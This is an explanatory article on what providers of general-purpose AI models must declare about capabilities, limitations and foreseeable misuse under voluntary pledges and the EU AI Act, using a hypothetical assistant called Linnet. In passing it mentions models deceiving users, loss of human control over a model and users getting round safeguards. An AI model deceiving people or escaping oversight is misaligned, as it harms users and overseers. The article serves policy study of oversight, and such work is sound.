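# What providers of general-purpose AI must declare about capabilities, limitations and foreseeable misuse

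## What a provider is asked to say about its own model

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Since 2023, governments have pressed developers to describe these models in writing, first through voluntary pledges and later through law. The descriptions cover what a model is for, what it can and cannot do, how people might misuse it and what the developer has done about that. They go by several names (model card, system card, transparency report, technical documentation) and differ in who can read them and whether anyone checks them.

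### Models, systems and the companies behind them

A model is a trained program that takes in text or images and produces an output. People rarely use a model on its own. An AI system is a usable product, such as a chatbot, that a company builds from one or more models by adding an interface, filters, monitoring and connections to other software. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common comparison of the model to an engine, which goes nowhere until somebody adds a chassis, wheels and steering. The difference matters for documentation because the filter that stops a harmful answer may belong to the product, so another company that licenses only the model may not get the filter.

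The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines "provider", "downstream provider" and "deployer", and the European Commission's *Article 3* page has the current definitions. A provider is a company or other body that develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, for money or free. A downstream provider builds a model into its own AI system. The model is usually someone else's, but the term also covers a firm that uses its own model. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses the finished system at work. An acceptable use policy, which the Act does not define, is a document in which a provider publishes its rules on what users may not do with the model.

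### Five statements about one assistant

Suppose a company sells an assistant named Linnet that answers questions, drafts letters, writes code and summarises documents. Other firms can build it into their own products. Linnet's provider would report under the same five headings as a real provider.

| Heading | What Linnet's provider might write |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Linnet helps adults with office work, study and programming. |
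| Capabilities | Linnet can summarise a 200-page contract and write working code in the common programming languages. |
| Limitations | Linnet sometimes invents court rulings, most often in answers about the law of small countries. |
| Foreseeable misuse | Fraudsters will ask Linnet for scam e-mails. Patients will ask it how much of a drug to take. |
| Mitigation | We trained Linnet to refuse requests for scam e-mails, and a filter scans its answers for drug doses. |

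Limitations are easily confused with misuse, but they cause harm even when the model is used properly. For example, a paralegal who uses Linnet exactly as advertised still gets a made-up court ruling. Misuse departs from the model's purpose and often depends on the model working well. Linnet's scam e-mails are dangerous because Linnet writes good letters. A provider that lists its model's capabilities frankly has therefore already identified much of what belongs in a list of misuses.

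The AI Act defines intended purpose as the use for which a system "is intended by the provider", as shown by the provider's instructions, technical documentation, sales material and promotional statements. An advertisement in which Linnet advises a patient on medication would count towards its intended purpose even if the manual ruled out medical advice. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose which "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The definition doesn't require intent to harm, so it covers a patient asking Linnet about a dose as well as a fraudster using it. It might also cover another company's AI agent that passes Linnet instructions Linnet's provider never had in mind.

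Both definitions apply to AI systems, not models. The Act's closest definition for models is that of systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It includes these models' "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, security and rights.

### From machine manuals to model cards

The term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is older than AI regulation. The Machinery Directive (European Parliament and Council, 2006) defined it as use that departs from the instructions but may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Manufacturers had to consider such misuse when designing a machine and when drafting its manual, which had to warn, where appropriate, against wrong uses that experience had shown might occur. The directive also required them to design out risk as far as possible first, then add protection such as guards against the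 remaining danger, and only then inform users of any risk still left, so a warning could not replace a guard.

In such a risk assessment, as Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes it, the analyst identifies the hazards of using or misusing the product, rates each for severity and likelihood, and places them on a grid to decide which to deal with first. This is manageable for a circular saw because people misuse saws in fairly few ways, and accident records show what those are.

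Machine learning had no comparable paperwork when Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed some in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They objected that errors came to light only after release, when the people affected reported them. Joy Buolamwini, for example, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. The paper's remedy was a model card, a record of one or two pages in nine sections that travels with the model. Its section on intended use has an entry for out-of-scope uses, based on the warning labels on food and toys. Another section covers what risks the model may carry, who might suffer them, how likely and how large the harms are, and what the developers did to mitigate them. With its performance figures and caveats, the card already has room for all five of Linnet's headings.

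The two sample cards in the paper, however, are for programs much smaller than Linnet, each of which does one job. One program detects smiles in photographs. Its card lists emotion detection as out of scope and shows that the program wrongly labels older men as smiling more often than it does other groups. The other is a classifier of "toxic" comments that is not intended for fully automated moderation. Its first version did badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The out-of-scope uses that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind were mostly honest mistakes, such as giving a colour photograph to a model that handles only black and white.

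The same entry is broader in the later template from *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), where developers state whether they built the model for specific tasks or as a general-purpose tool, and include "potential misuse cases" among the out-of-scope uses. Some developers have also moved from model cards to system cards, which cover the product around the model as well. Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises from the interaction of data, model and product. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish system cards for their leading models.

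### The pledges of 2023

Governments took up this kind of reporting in July 2023, when several AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to report publicly on "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The companies promised a report for every significant new release, covering the safety evaluations they had carried out, the limitations that affect where the model is fit for use, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

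The promise to publish reports applied only to models more powerful overall than anything then on release, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company could release a weaker model without one. Companies could also leave out findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. That exception is hard to object to, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen is itself a hazard, but it leaves the company to judge what to withhold. The commitments provided for outside experts to help test the models, but not for anyone to check the finished report.

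Later that year the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, repeated the formula almost word for word in its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It added that developers should keep the reports up to date, cover risks to human rights, and write clearly enough for users to interpret the system's output. Under a separate action in the code, developers should watch for misuse after release and respond to it. This is useful because any list of foreseeable misuse that a company writes before launch will be partly wrong.

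The code is also voluntary, but it now has a reporting scheme. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026), who reviewed the first round of reports for the Brookings Institution, found that reporting was useful to companies both internally and externally, and that the scheme's flexibility let many kinds of organisation take part. The OECD (2026), the intergovernmental body that collects the reports, launched a revised version of the scheme in June 2026 and invites participants to update their reports every year.

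### Article 13, a full duty that does not yet apply

Article 13 of the AI Act puts a version of this list into law for high-risk AI systems, which include AI for sensitive uses such as screening job applicants and AI in certain regulated products. If a software firm builds a hiring tool on Linnet, it must give the employers who use the tool instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. A false statement in those instructions would therefore be a breach.

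The instructions begin with the tool's purpose, such as ranking applications for office jobs so that a recruiter can read them in a sensible order. They give the accuracy that the firm measured and that employers can expect, along with foreseeable conditions that would change it, such as badly scanned CVs. Where appropriate, they report how the tool performs for particular groups of people. They also describe the measures for human oversight. They must set out any known or foreseeable circumstance, in proper use or "under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse", that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. An obvious example is a busy recruiter who rejects everyone below the top ten without opening their files. The firm would have to include this case even if the manual tells recruiters to read the files.

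These instructions are for employers. The firm must also draw up a separate technical file to show the authorities that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Act calls the process of demonstrating compliance "conformity assessment", and for some systems an outside body carries it out.

None of this is binding yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reports in its *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) that the rules for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI inside the regulated products of Annex I. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the EU has a separate documentation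 form for those duties.

### A model without a single purpose

Article 13 suits the hiring tool, which has a single purpose, but it does not suit Linnet. The first problem is that misuse is defined as use outside a system's purpose, so the provider determines how much misuse it has to declare by how broadly it writes that purpose. If it writes that Linnet helps people with writing, a scam e-mail is arguably within the purpose, and almost nothing counts as misuse. If it writes a narrow purpose and a long acceptable use policy, thousands of ordinary requests count as misuse, and the term no longer distinguishes the dangerous ones.

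Accuracy is also harder to measure for a general-purpose model than for a smile detector, which has only one task. Linnet has one accuracy figure for contract summaries, another for Python code and another for Estonian tax law. It has none for most of the things people will try, because the provider never thought to test them.

Customers can also change a system's purpose themselves. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft's acceptable use policy forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at a customer's office does it anyway. Under the AI Act, whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. A lawyer at the firm William Fry calls this a potential "massive time bomb" because a company might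 become such a provider without noticing.

The 2026 amendments make the wording of that policy matter even more. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider must help the new one, including by telling it about "known limitations and failure modes". But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A one-sentence prohibition can therefore release Linnet's provider from explaining Linnet's faults to a company that ignored it. There is a reasonable case for the exemption, since a provider can hardly support uses it has ruled out, but it gives providers a reason to forbid a use rather than document it. A firm that openly integrates Linnet into a high-risk product is better placed, because the Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information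 the supplier will provide.

Lawmakers can also write rules that do not depend on a system's stated purpose. The same amendments ban AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems that providers intend for this use, as well as any system that lacks adequate safeguards and whose design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". In the second case, the provider's stated purpose does not decide whether the ban applies. This approach works for harms that legislators can name in advance, but it helps less with the many they have not thought of.

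### Who reads a declaration, and what it proves

Mitchell and colleagues listed seven kinds of reader for a model card, including software developers and people affected by a model's decisions. For general-purpose models, the main readers are downstream companies, the public and regulators, and these groups want rather different documents.

The firm that builds the hiring tool needs to know which kinds of input cause Linnet to fail, how often it fails, and whether the refusals and filters come with the model or exist only in the provider's own chatbot. It also needs to know when a new version changes any of this. Members of the public need far less detail, mainly a plain statement of what they should not rely on Linnet for. Some will want more, and Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people harmed by a model could use its card to seek redress. A regulator has to decide whether the provider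 met its obligations, so it needs the evidence behind the statements, including test methods and results too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish. A public document that lacks detail therefore does not show that the regulator's file lacks it too, and a public report of the kind California law requires cannot replace the confidential one.

The difference between declaring a risk, reducing it and proving that it was reduced matters especially to regulators. Linnet's provider declares a risk when it writes that fraudsters will ask for scam e-mails. It reduces the risk if the training and the filter stop some of those e-mails. An acceptable use policy that forbids fraud gives the provider grounds to close an account, but it doesn't change what the model will write. To prove the reduction, a tester could send Linnet five hundred scam requests in several languages and under innocent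 pretexts, with the safeguards on and then with them off. The tester would count the usable e-mails each time and describe the method well enough for a stranger to repeat the count.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They thought it unlikely that standard formats would soon be strict enough to prevent misleading cards, so they recommended using cards alongside third-party audits, adversarial testing and better ways for users to report problems.

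## The European Union's documentation form for all general-purpose models

The AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models to document them, and since July 2025 the EU has offered a standard form for this. The form has fields for a model's intended uses, its size and the energy used to train it, but none for what the model does well, where it fails or how people might misuse it. Two earlier drafts of the Act would have required much of the missing information.

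### What the Council and Parliament proposed

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose AI. The Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments negotiate, added some in December 2022. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) would have required any general-purpose system that somebody might use for a high-risk purpose to meet the rules for high-risk systems, including the detailed instructions required by Article 13. The Commission would first have had to adapt those rules to general-purpose systems, within 18 months of the Act coming into force.

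This draft addressed the problem that a provider can reduce the misuse it has to declare by describing its system's purpose narrowly. The "intended purpose" of a general-purpose system was to mean its possible high-risk uses, whatever the provider had written. If an employer could use Linnet to rank job applicants, its provider would have had to consider those applicants in the documentation, even if it had stated that Linnet was for drafting letters.

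Under Article 4c of the Council's text, the duties would not have applied if the provider explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions. The provider had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion was invalid if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that learned of misuse on the market also had to take proportionate measures to prevent more of it. If Linnet's provider forbade recruiters to use it while its own sales staff knew that dozens of them did, the prohibition would not have exempted the provider from the duties.

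Read strictly, the condition would have exempted few providers, because anyone who runs a popular assistant has reason to expect that some customers will ignore the instructions. The current Act is more lenient, because it exempts providers that forbid high-risk uses even if they foresaw the misuse.

BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' groups, objected to the Council's approach from the start. It argued that regulating general-purpose AI so broadly contradicted the Act's logic of setting stricter rules for riskier uses. It also warned that Europe would lose access to systems that rely on general-purpose AI in high-risk areas.

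In its amendments of June 2023, the European Parliament instead proposed regulating the model itself, which it called a foundation model, and requiring providers to register each one in an EU database. In one field, the provider would describe the model's capabilities and limitations, the "reasonably foreseeable risks", the measures taken against them, and any remaining risks, explaining why it could not mitigate them. Other fields would cover the model's performance on benchmarks, which are standard tests, and the results of internal and external testing.

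Linnet's provider would have had to write that Linnet invents court rulings and that fraudsters may use it for scam e-mails. It would have described the training and the filter that stop some of those e-mails, and would have had to admit that others get through, perhaps because a good scam e-mail looks just like a real letter from a bank. The entry doesn't use the word "misuse", but it is hard to see how a list of foreseeable risks could leave out fraud.

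### The last months of negotiation

In the autumn of 2023, negotiators had to merge the Council's and Parliament's texts. Microsoft's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a set of recommendations dated 11 September, urged them to delete the Council's Articles 4a to 4c. Microsoft argued that these articles treated nearly every system without a specific purpose as high-risk in advance, although many such systems pose little risk. The company preferred Parliament's focus on models but wanted lighter duties. It proposed changing Parliament's "reasonably foreseeable" risks to "identified" risks and its "extensive" documentation to "appropriate" documentation.

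It argued that risks mostly depend on context, and that a model's developer cannot foresee many of the specific uses, whereas the company that deploys it for a particular job can. This is partly right, since Linnet's provider cannot know that a school in Porto will grade essays with it. But a duty that covers only identified risks requires the least from a provider that has looked for none. An outsider can apply the "reasonably foreseeable" standard by asking what a careful developer would have expected, regardless of what this developer wrote down.

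Microsoft, one of the largest companies affected, said that documentation should focus on capabilities and limitations, among other things, as long as the law protected trade secrets. It also drafted a recital, an explanatory passage at the front of a law, about the information that makers of high-risk systems might receive. Its examples included a summary of test methods and the steps taken against "known and reasonably foreseeable risks". At least on paper, Microsoft was ready to accept more than the final list contains.

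On 1 December 2023, researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models proposed a compromise. Every commercial provider would publish a transparency report on its website, in the EU database and wherever it distributed the model. The report would list the model's significant capabilities and limitations, its foreseeable risks and the mitigation for each, and its intended, permitted, restricted and prohibited uses.

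The researchers took the part on risks from Parliament's amendment with one change. Parliament's version required providers to explain why remaining risks "cannot be mitigated", while the Stanford version only required them to explain why those risks "are not mitigated". The researchers called this a weakening, but it may produce more honest answers, because a provider could write that a filter would have been too expensive instead of having to show that no filter was possible.

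They also estimated the cost of each item, counting only the technical work beyond what developers do anyway. They rated capabilities and limitations a "minimal cost", reasoning that every developer already knows them, and gave evaluations and lists of uses the same rating. They rated risks and mitigations "some cost". The researchers conceded that these informal judgments, which left out lawyers' time, might be inaccurate. Even so, it was fair of them to ask developers who call compliance expensive to name the items that make it so.

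The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a compromise text its presidency circulated on 28 November, already contained the present documentation duties almost word for word, along with two annexes listing the minimum contents of the documentation. It required every provider of a general-purpose model to document its evaluation results and its method for identifying limitations. The adopted annexes require these items only for models with systemic risk.

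According to a footnote in the same compromise, a provider that wanted to exclude high-risk uses of a general-purpose system should not only prohibit them but also supply technical means to prevent them, for example by having the system refuse certain prompts. Neither annex in the adopted Act contains a similar provision.

### A broad duty with a narrow list

The documentation duties are now in Article 53. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, a provider must supply information to companies that intend to build its model into their own systems. The information must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act, and include at least the elements in Annex XII.

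That minimum list, on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, starts with the tasks the provider intends the model to perform, the kinds of system that can include it and the acceptable use policies. It also covers the release date, the methods of distribution, the architecture, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the formats of inputs and outputs, the licence, the means of integration and the training data. It has no item for capabilities, limitations or misuse.

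The intended tasks describe what the provider hopes the model is for, but not its capabilities. Linnet's provider intends it to summarise contracts, but a law firm also needs to know whether it drops the termination clause from one contract in fifty.

A separate list, in Section 1 of Annex XI, covers the file that every provider must keep for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and for the national authorities that supervise AI systems. Prighter's *Annex XI* page reproduces the annex, and Section 1 has items for design choices, computing power and energy consumption but nothing on misuse, capabilities or limitations. Some commercial summaries of the Act are therefore wrong to report that this file must describe foreseeable misuse. Evaluation results and the "identification of limitations" appear only in Section 2, which applies to models with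 systemic risk.

Both annexes are minimums, so a provider that has completed the list for downstream companies has met only one of the two conditions in Article 53 and must also give those companies a good understanding of the model. For the authorities' file, the main text of Article 53 includes "the results of its evaluation" in the technical documentation of every general-purpose model, although Section 1 of the annex does not list them. On a plain reading, a provider that has tested its model must put the results in the file.

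### The form, field by field

The Model Documentation Form is an appendix to the Transparency Chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that independent experts wrote to help providers comply with the Act. Oliver and Bommasani (2025), who chaired the working group that drafted the chapter, introduce the form in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* as a user-friendly way to compile the required information in one place.

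According to the law firm Freshfields, an earlier draft of the Code required an acceptable use policy to contain a statement of purpose, the acceptable and prohibited uses, security protocols, and rules for cutting off users who misuse the model. The *Model Documentation Form* was introduced with the third draft. In the final version of the form, a provider only has to link to its policy, attach a copy or indicate that none exists.

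The table below shows six of the fields with entries for Linnet. In this example, its provider answers truthfully but writes no more than it must.

| Field | What the provider enters | Linnet's entry | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | A link, a copy or a statement that none exists | None exists. | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers |
| Intended uses | Either the intended uses or the restricted and prohibited ones (200 words recommended) | Drafting, translation, data analysis, programming assistance and a variety of natural language tasks. | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers |
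| Type and nature of AI systems | Either the kinds of system that can include the model or the kinds that should not (up to 300 words recommended) | Conversational assistants, decision support systems and creative AI systems. | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers |
| Design of the training process | The main steps, techniques and aims (400 words recommended) | We trained Linnet to predict the next word, then to give the answers that people preferred. | AI Office, national authorities |
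| Unsuitable data sources | Any methods for detecting, for example, illegal content (400 words recommended) | We removed pages from websites on a block list. | AI Office, national authorities |
| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures | 4,100 MWh | AI Office, national authorities |

The entry for intended uses is thirteen words long, mostly taken from the examples printed in the form. The form recommends 200 words, so the AI Office might well consider the entry too short, but the recommendation is not a minimum. A firm that wants to build a hiring tool on Linnet learns from these entries that Linnet can go into a decision support system, but not that it invents court rulings or whether the filter for drug doses comes with the model. A conscientious provider could add all this, but no field calls for it.

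Providers can list either intended or prohibited uses, which weakens the field further. A provider that lists prohibited uses may leave out whatever EU or international law already forbids, so it could omit biological weapons and mention only gambling advice, for example. The form does require the entry to match the provider's instructions, terms and advertising. If Linnet's advertisements show it advising a patient on medication, a list of intended uses ought to include medical advice, but a list of prohibited uses need not mention it. A provider that would rather not declare a use it advertises therefore has a reason to list prohibited uses instead. A provider may also write "N/A" if its licence is incompatible with specifying either kind of use.

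The linked acceptable use policy can be long and careful, and it shows which misuses the provider thought of. But knowing that fraud is against the rules rarely helps a downstream company unless it also knows how often the model refuses to help with fraud.

Providers could describe safeguards in the fields on training. Linnet's provider might mention there that it trained the model to refuse requests for scam e-mails. But the form's description of the training process is only for the authorities, so the firm with the hiring tool would not see it. Downstream companies do receive information about the training data, such as its type and origin and how the provider cleaned it.

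Elsewhere the form requires precise answers, such as the computing power used in training to two significant figures and the training time in days on named chips. The contrast arises because the drafters mostly turned the annexes' items into boxes, and those items cover computing power, training time and energy but not errors. It is less clear why the drafters did not add a box for the evaluation results that Article 53 names.

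### Who gets to read it

The provider must give downstream companies their part of the documentation without waiting for a request. The authorities receive their part only when the AI Office asks for it, so it may sit in the provider's records for years without anyone outside reading it. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and may ask only for items strictly necessary for its task at that time. A national authority investigating the hiring tool goes through the AI Office rather than approaching Linnet's provider directly.

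The public has no right to see this documentation. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a web edition of this part of the Code, providers must publish contact details through which the AI Office and downstream companies can request information. The Code only encourages them to consider publishing the documentation, in whole or in part. Article 53 separately requires a public summary of the content used for training, which is useful to authors and publishers but of little use to someone who wants to know what the model gets wrong. A job applicant rejected by the hiring tool could find out which kinds of data Linnet was trained on, but not whether it misreads foreign diplomas.

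### Asking for the rest

Measure 1.2 of the Code partly makes up for the missing fields by letting downstream companies request additional information they need to have a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. The provider must answer within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after the request unless circumstances are exceptional.

This could work well for a company with a precise question. The firm with the hiring tool might ask how often Linnet misreads two-column CVs, whether its refusals still hold when another company writes the instructions, and which languages the provider has tested. The answers would be more useful than a general paragraph about limitations written for every customer. The firm could also ask about misuse, though it will have a stronger case for doing so once Article 13 applies to its own instructions for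 employers.

The arrangement nevertheless shifts work to the customer. Article 53 requires the provider to make available documents that give a good understanding of the model, whether or not the customer asks. Under the Code, customers get much of that information only if they know what to ask. A small firm that does not know models can invent court rulings will not ask about them. The provider may also withhold trade secrets. If it never tested the model on two-column CVs, it can truthfully answer that it does not know, because the measure does not oblige anyone to produce new test results.

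A company that gets no satisfactory answer can report suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55 through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on 31 July. Complainants must explain why they count as downstream providers and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the case. The Commission handles complaints confidentially, but complainants must give their names, which may deter some firms. Stanford CRFM pointed out during the negotiations that model providers often have far more bargaining power than their customers, and a company whose whole product runs on Linnet will hesitate to report its supplier.

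The Code also requires providers to have the documentation ready when they put the model on the market, update it when relevant facts change, and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model's release. If Linnet harms somebody in 2030, the AI Office can then ask for the version that was current at the time and compare it with what the provider wrote later. Providers don't have to use the form itself, as long as they record the same information.

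Measure 1.3 sets record-keeping duties. Providers must control the documents for quality and integrity, retain them as evidence of compliance, and protect them from unintended changes. The provider does the checking itself, without an outside auditor. The measure also lacks Article 13's explicit requirement that instructions for high-risk systems be complete and correct. A provider could therefore comply with the measure without making Linnet's thirteen words any more informative.

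### Open models and missing signatures

Article 53 exempts providers from documenting a model for the authorities and downstream companies if they release it under a free and open-source licence that lets others use, modify and distribute it. To qualify, they must also publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and exempt providers must still meet the duties on copyright and training content.

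There are good reasons to exempt open models. Anyone can download and test one, and a volunteer project may have nobody available to answer requests within 14 days. But a model's parameters do not reveal what the developer found in its own tests. A company that builds on an open model must rediscover any faults the developer found, unless the developer published them.

The Code also limits what companies are expected to document when they modify a model. Suppose a legal publisher retrains Linnet on Estonian statutes and becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model. It names Linnet as the base and documents only its own changes. This is sensible, since the publisher knows little about how Linnet was built. But the publisher's customers then depend on two sets of documents, neither of which has a field for recording that a model invents court rulings.

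Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, which concerns the most capable models. The Transparency Chapter, which contains the form and the 14-day rule, therefore does not bind xAI.

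Companies that have not signed the Code must still obey Article 53 if they offer models in the EU and do not qualify for the open-source exemption. They must show the Commission by "alternative adequate means" that they comply. They could in theory supply more than the form contains, including a full account of their models' weaknesses. But the Commission would find it difficult to demand much more from them than it accepts from signatories, because it and the AI Board, a body of representatives of the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

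### Whether a short form is enough

The best argument for keeping the form short is that it applies to many different providers. Google and small developers such as Pleias use the same template, and the Act adjusts the documentation for authorities to the "size and risk profile of the model". A small company with a modest translation model should not have to write at length about bioterrorism. Providers of the few models that might help with such attacks have additional duties.

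Microsoft's point about context also supports keeping the form short. Nobody can list all the uses of a model like Linnet, and a provider that tried would produce pages of speculation that soon went out of date. Its lawyers would probably add every conceivable misuse to protect the company, making the two or three that matter hard to find. A short form with a right to ask questions may serve a competent customer better.

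But this argument applies to uses, not limitations. Linnet's provider knows from its own tests that Linnet invented rulings, and can report this without imagining what customers will do. If the Stanford estimate is roughly right, writing it down is a small burden, and even Microsoft's paper accepted a description of limitations. A 200-word field for known failures would have been no longer than the one for intended uses.

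Misuse is harder to describe on a form, because a useful entry requires judging which abuses are likely and how serious they are. But the standard of reasonable foreseeability, which manufacturers of machinery have worked with for years, has never required a complete list. Linnet's provider could name the five kinds of abuse its staff see most often and state what it does about each.

The other common objection is that the documentation would reveal trade secrets, which Article 53 expressly protects. This concern is real for training data and methods, which a competitor could copy. It is weaker for limitations, since any customer can discover by using Linnet that it invents rulings. Details of safeguards are more sensitive, because a fraudster who knows exactly how a filter works can evade it. That risk is a reason to control who reads the details, but not to omit them from a file for the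 AI Office, whose staff must keep what they receive confidential.

The form already lets providers disclose different amounts of detail to different recipients. A provider can give the AI Office an exact number of parameters and everyone else a range, and it can withhold the details of training from downstream companies. The drafters could have treated misuse the same way, with a general description for downstream companies and the test results for the authorities.

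The Commission could add an item on known limitations and another on foreseeable misuse without a new law. Article 53 empowers it to amend both annexes by delegated act "in light of evolving technological developments".

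## The European Union's Model Report for the most capable models

The EU asks about a model's weaknesses and possible misuse when the model is capable enough to cause large-scale harm, although its documentation form has no field for either. Companies that sign the Safety and Security Chapter of the Code of Practice promise to send the AI Office a Model Report on each such model when they release it. The report describes what the model can do, how somebody might use it to cause a disaster, how well the safeguards work and why the company decided to release it.

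### Which models carry systemic risk

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that at least match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need just under twelve days for that many. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models with systemic risk.

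The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text, includes a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. They wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold, let providers contest the presumption quickly, or consider capabilities as well as computing power. The Act, as amended in July 2026, keeps the 10²⁵ threshold. Their worry is reasonable, because a Model Report takes far more work than the form, and a company well behind the leaders may cross the threshold simply because computing has become cheaper.

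### What the Act itself requires

*Article 55* requires the providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The article doesn't mention a report before release.

Annex XI, Section 2, adds to the technical file that every provider keeps. In the version that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the provider of a model with systemic risk must describe in detail how it evaluated the model and the results, including its criteria, metrics and method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, it must also describe its adversarial testing, the adjustments it made to the model afterwards and the system's architecture. The annex does not clearly require a list of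 the limitations found, although honest evaluation results should contain them. Signatories of the Code cover this section through Measure 10.1 of the chapter. They keep the information for at least ten years after the model goes on the market and give it to the AI Office on request.

The Model Report exists only in the Code, and signatories send it without waiting for a request. CSET expects the chapter to indicate the depth and rigour the Commission may want from companies that comply with Article 55 without signing. The Code also states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" (Zacherl's *Code of Practice*, 2025, an unofficial web edition).

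### The Framework and the four named risks

A signatory needs a Safety and Security Framework before it can write a Model Report. The Framework sets out how the signatory manages systemic risk across all its models. For each risk, it defines tiers of capability, lists the safeguards for each tier and explains how the signatory decides whether the risk is acceptable. The signatory also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. It must approve the Framework at least two weeks before it releases the model, and it gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

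Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers; and loss of human control over the model. Signatories must also look for other risks, and the chapter's examples range from discrimination to child sexual abuse material. Apart from loss of control, the four risks mostly concern misuse on a larger scale than ordinary fraud. Linnet's scam e-mails would appear in the report only if its provider concluded that they threatened, say, economic security across the EU.

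Much the same applies to limitations. The chapter's list of possible sources of systemic risk includes a lack of reliability and a tendency to "hallucinate", or make things up. Linnet's invented court rulings are therefore relevant to the Model Report if they could cause widespread harm, perhaps because courts in several countries had started to rely on Linnet. The firm that builds a hiring tool on Linnet does not receive the report in any case, and still has to ask the provider its questions.

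### Commitment 7, from description to delivery

Commitment 7 of the chapter sets out the contents of the Model Report in seven measures. Under Measure 7.1, the provider describes the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. Propensities are tendencies, such as deceiving users, and affordances are what the model's setting allows it to do, such as running code or searching the web. The provider also explains how it trained the model, how the model differs from the provider's other models, and how people have used the model and are expected to use it, including inside the company to develop, oversee or test other models. If Linnet comes in an ordinary version and a version for security firms that refuses fewer requests, the report must cover both and explain how their risks and safeguards differ.

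The provider also states how it intends the model to behave. It gives the principles the model should follow, how the model should rank conflicting instructions, the topics on which it should refuse requests, and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message. A tester can check the refusals fairly easily by asking the model about each topic.

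Measure 7.2 requires the provider to justify going ahead by explaining in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable and showing its safety margin. The margin allows for gains in capability after testing, tests that missed some of what the model can do, and safeguards that users get around. The provider also names the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. Linnet's provider might write that the risk is acceptable only as long as nobody outside the company has a copy of the parameters. If somebody steals them, the justification fails on the company's own terms, and the company must update the report. The provider also describes how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

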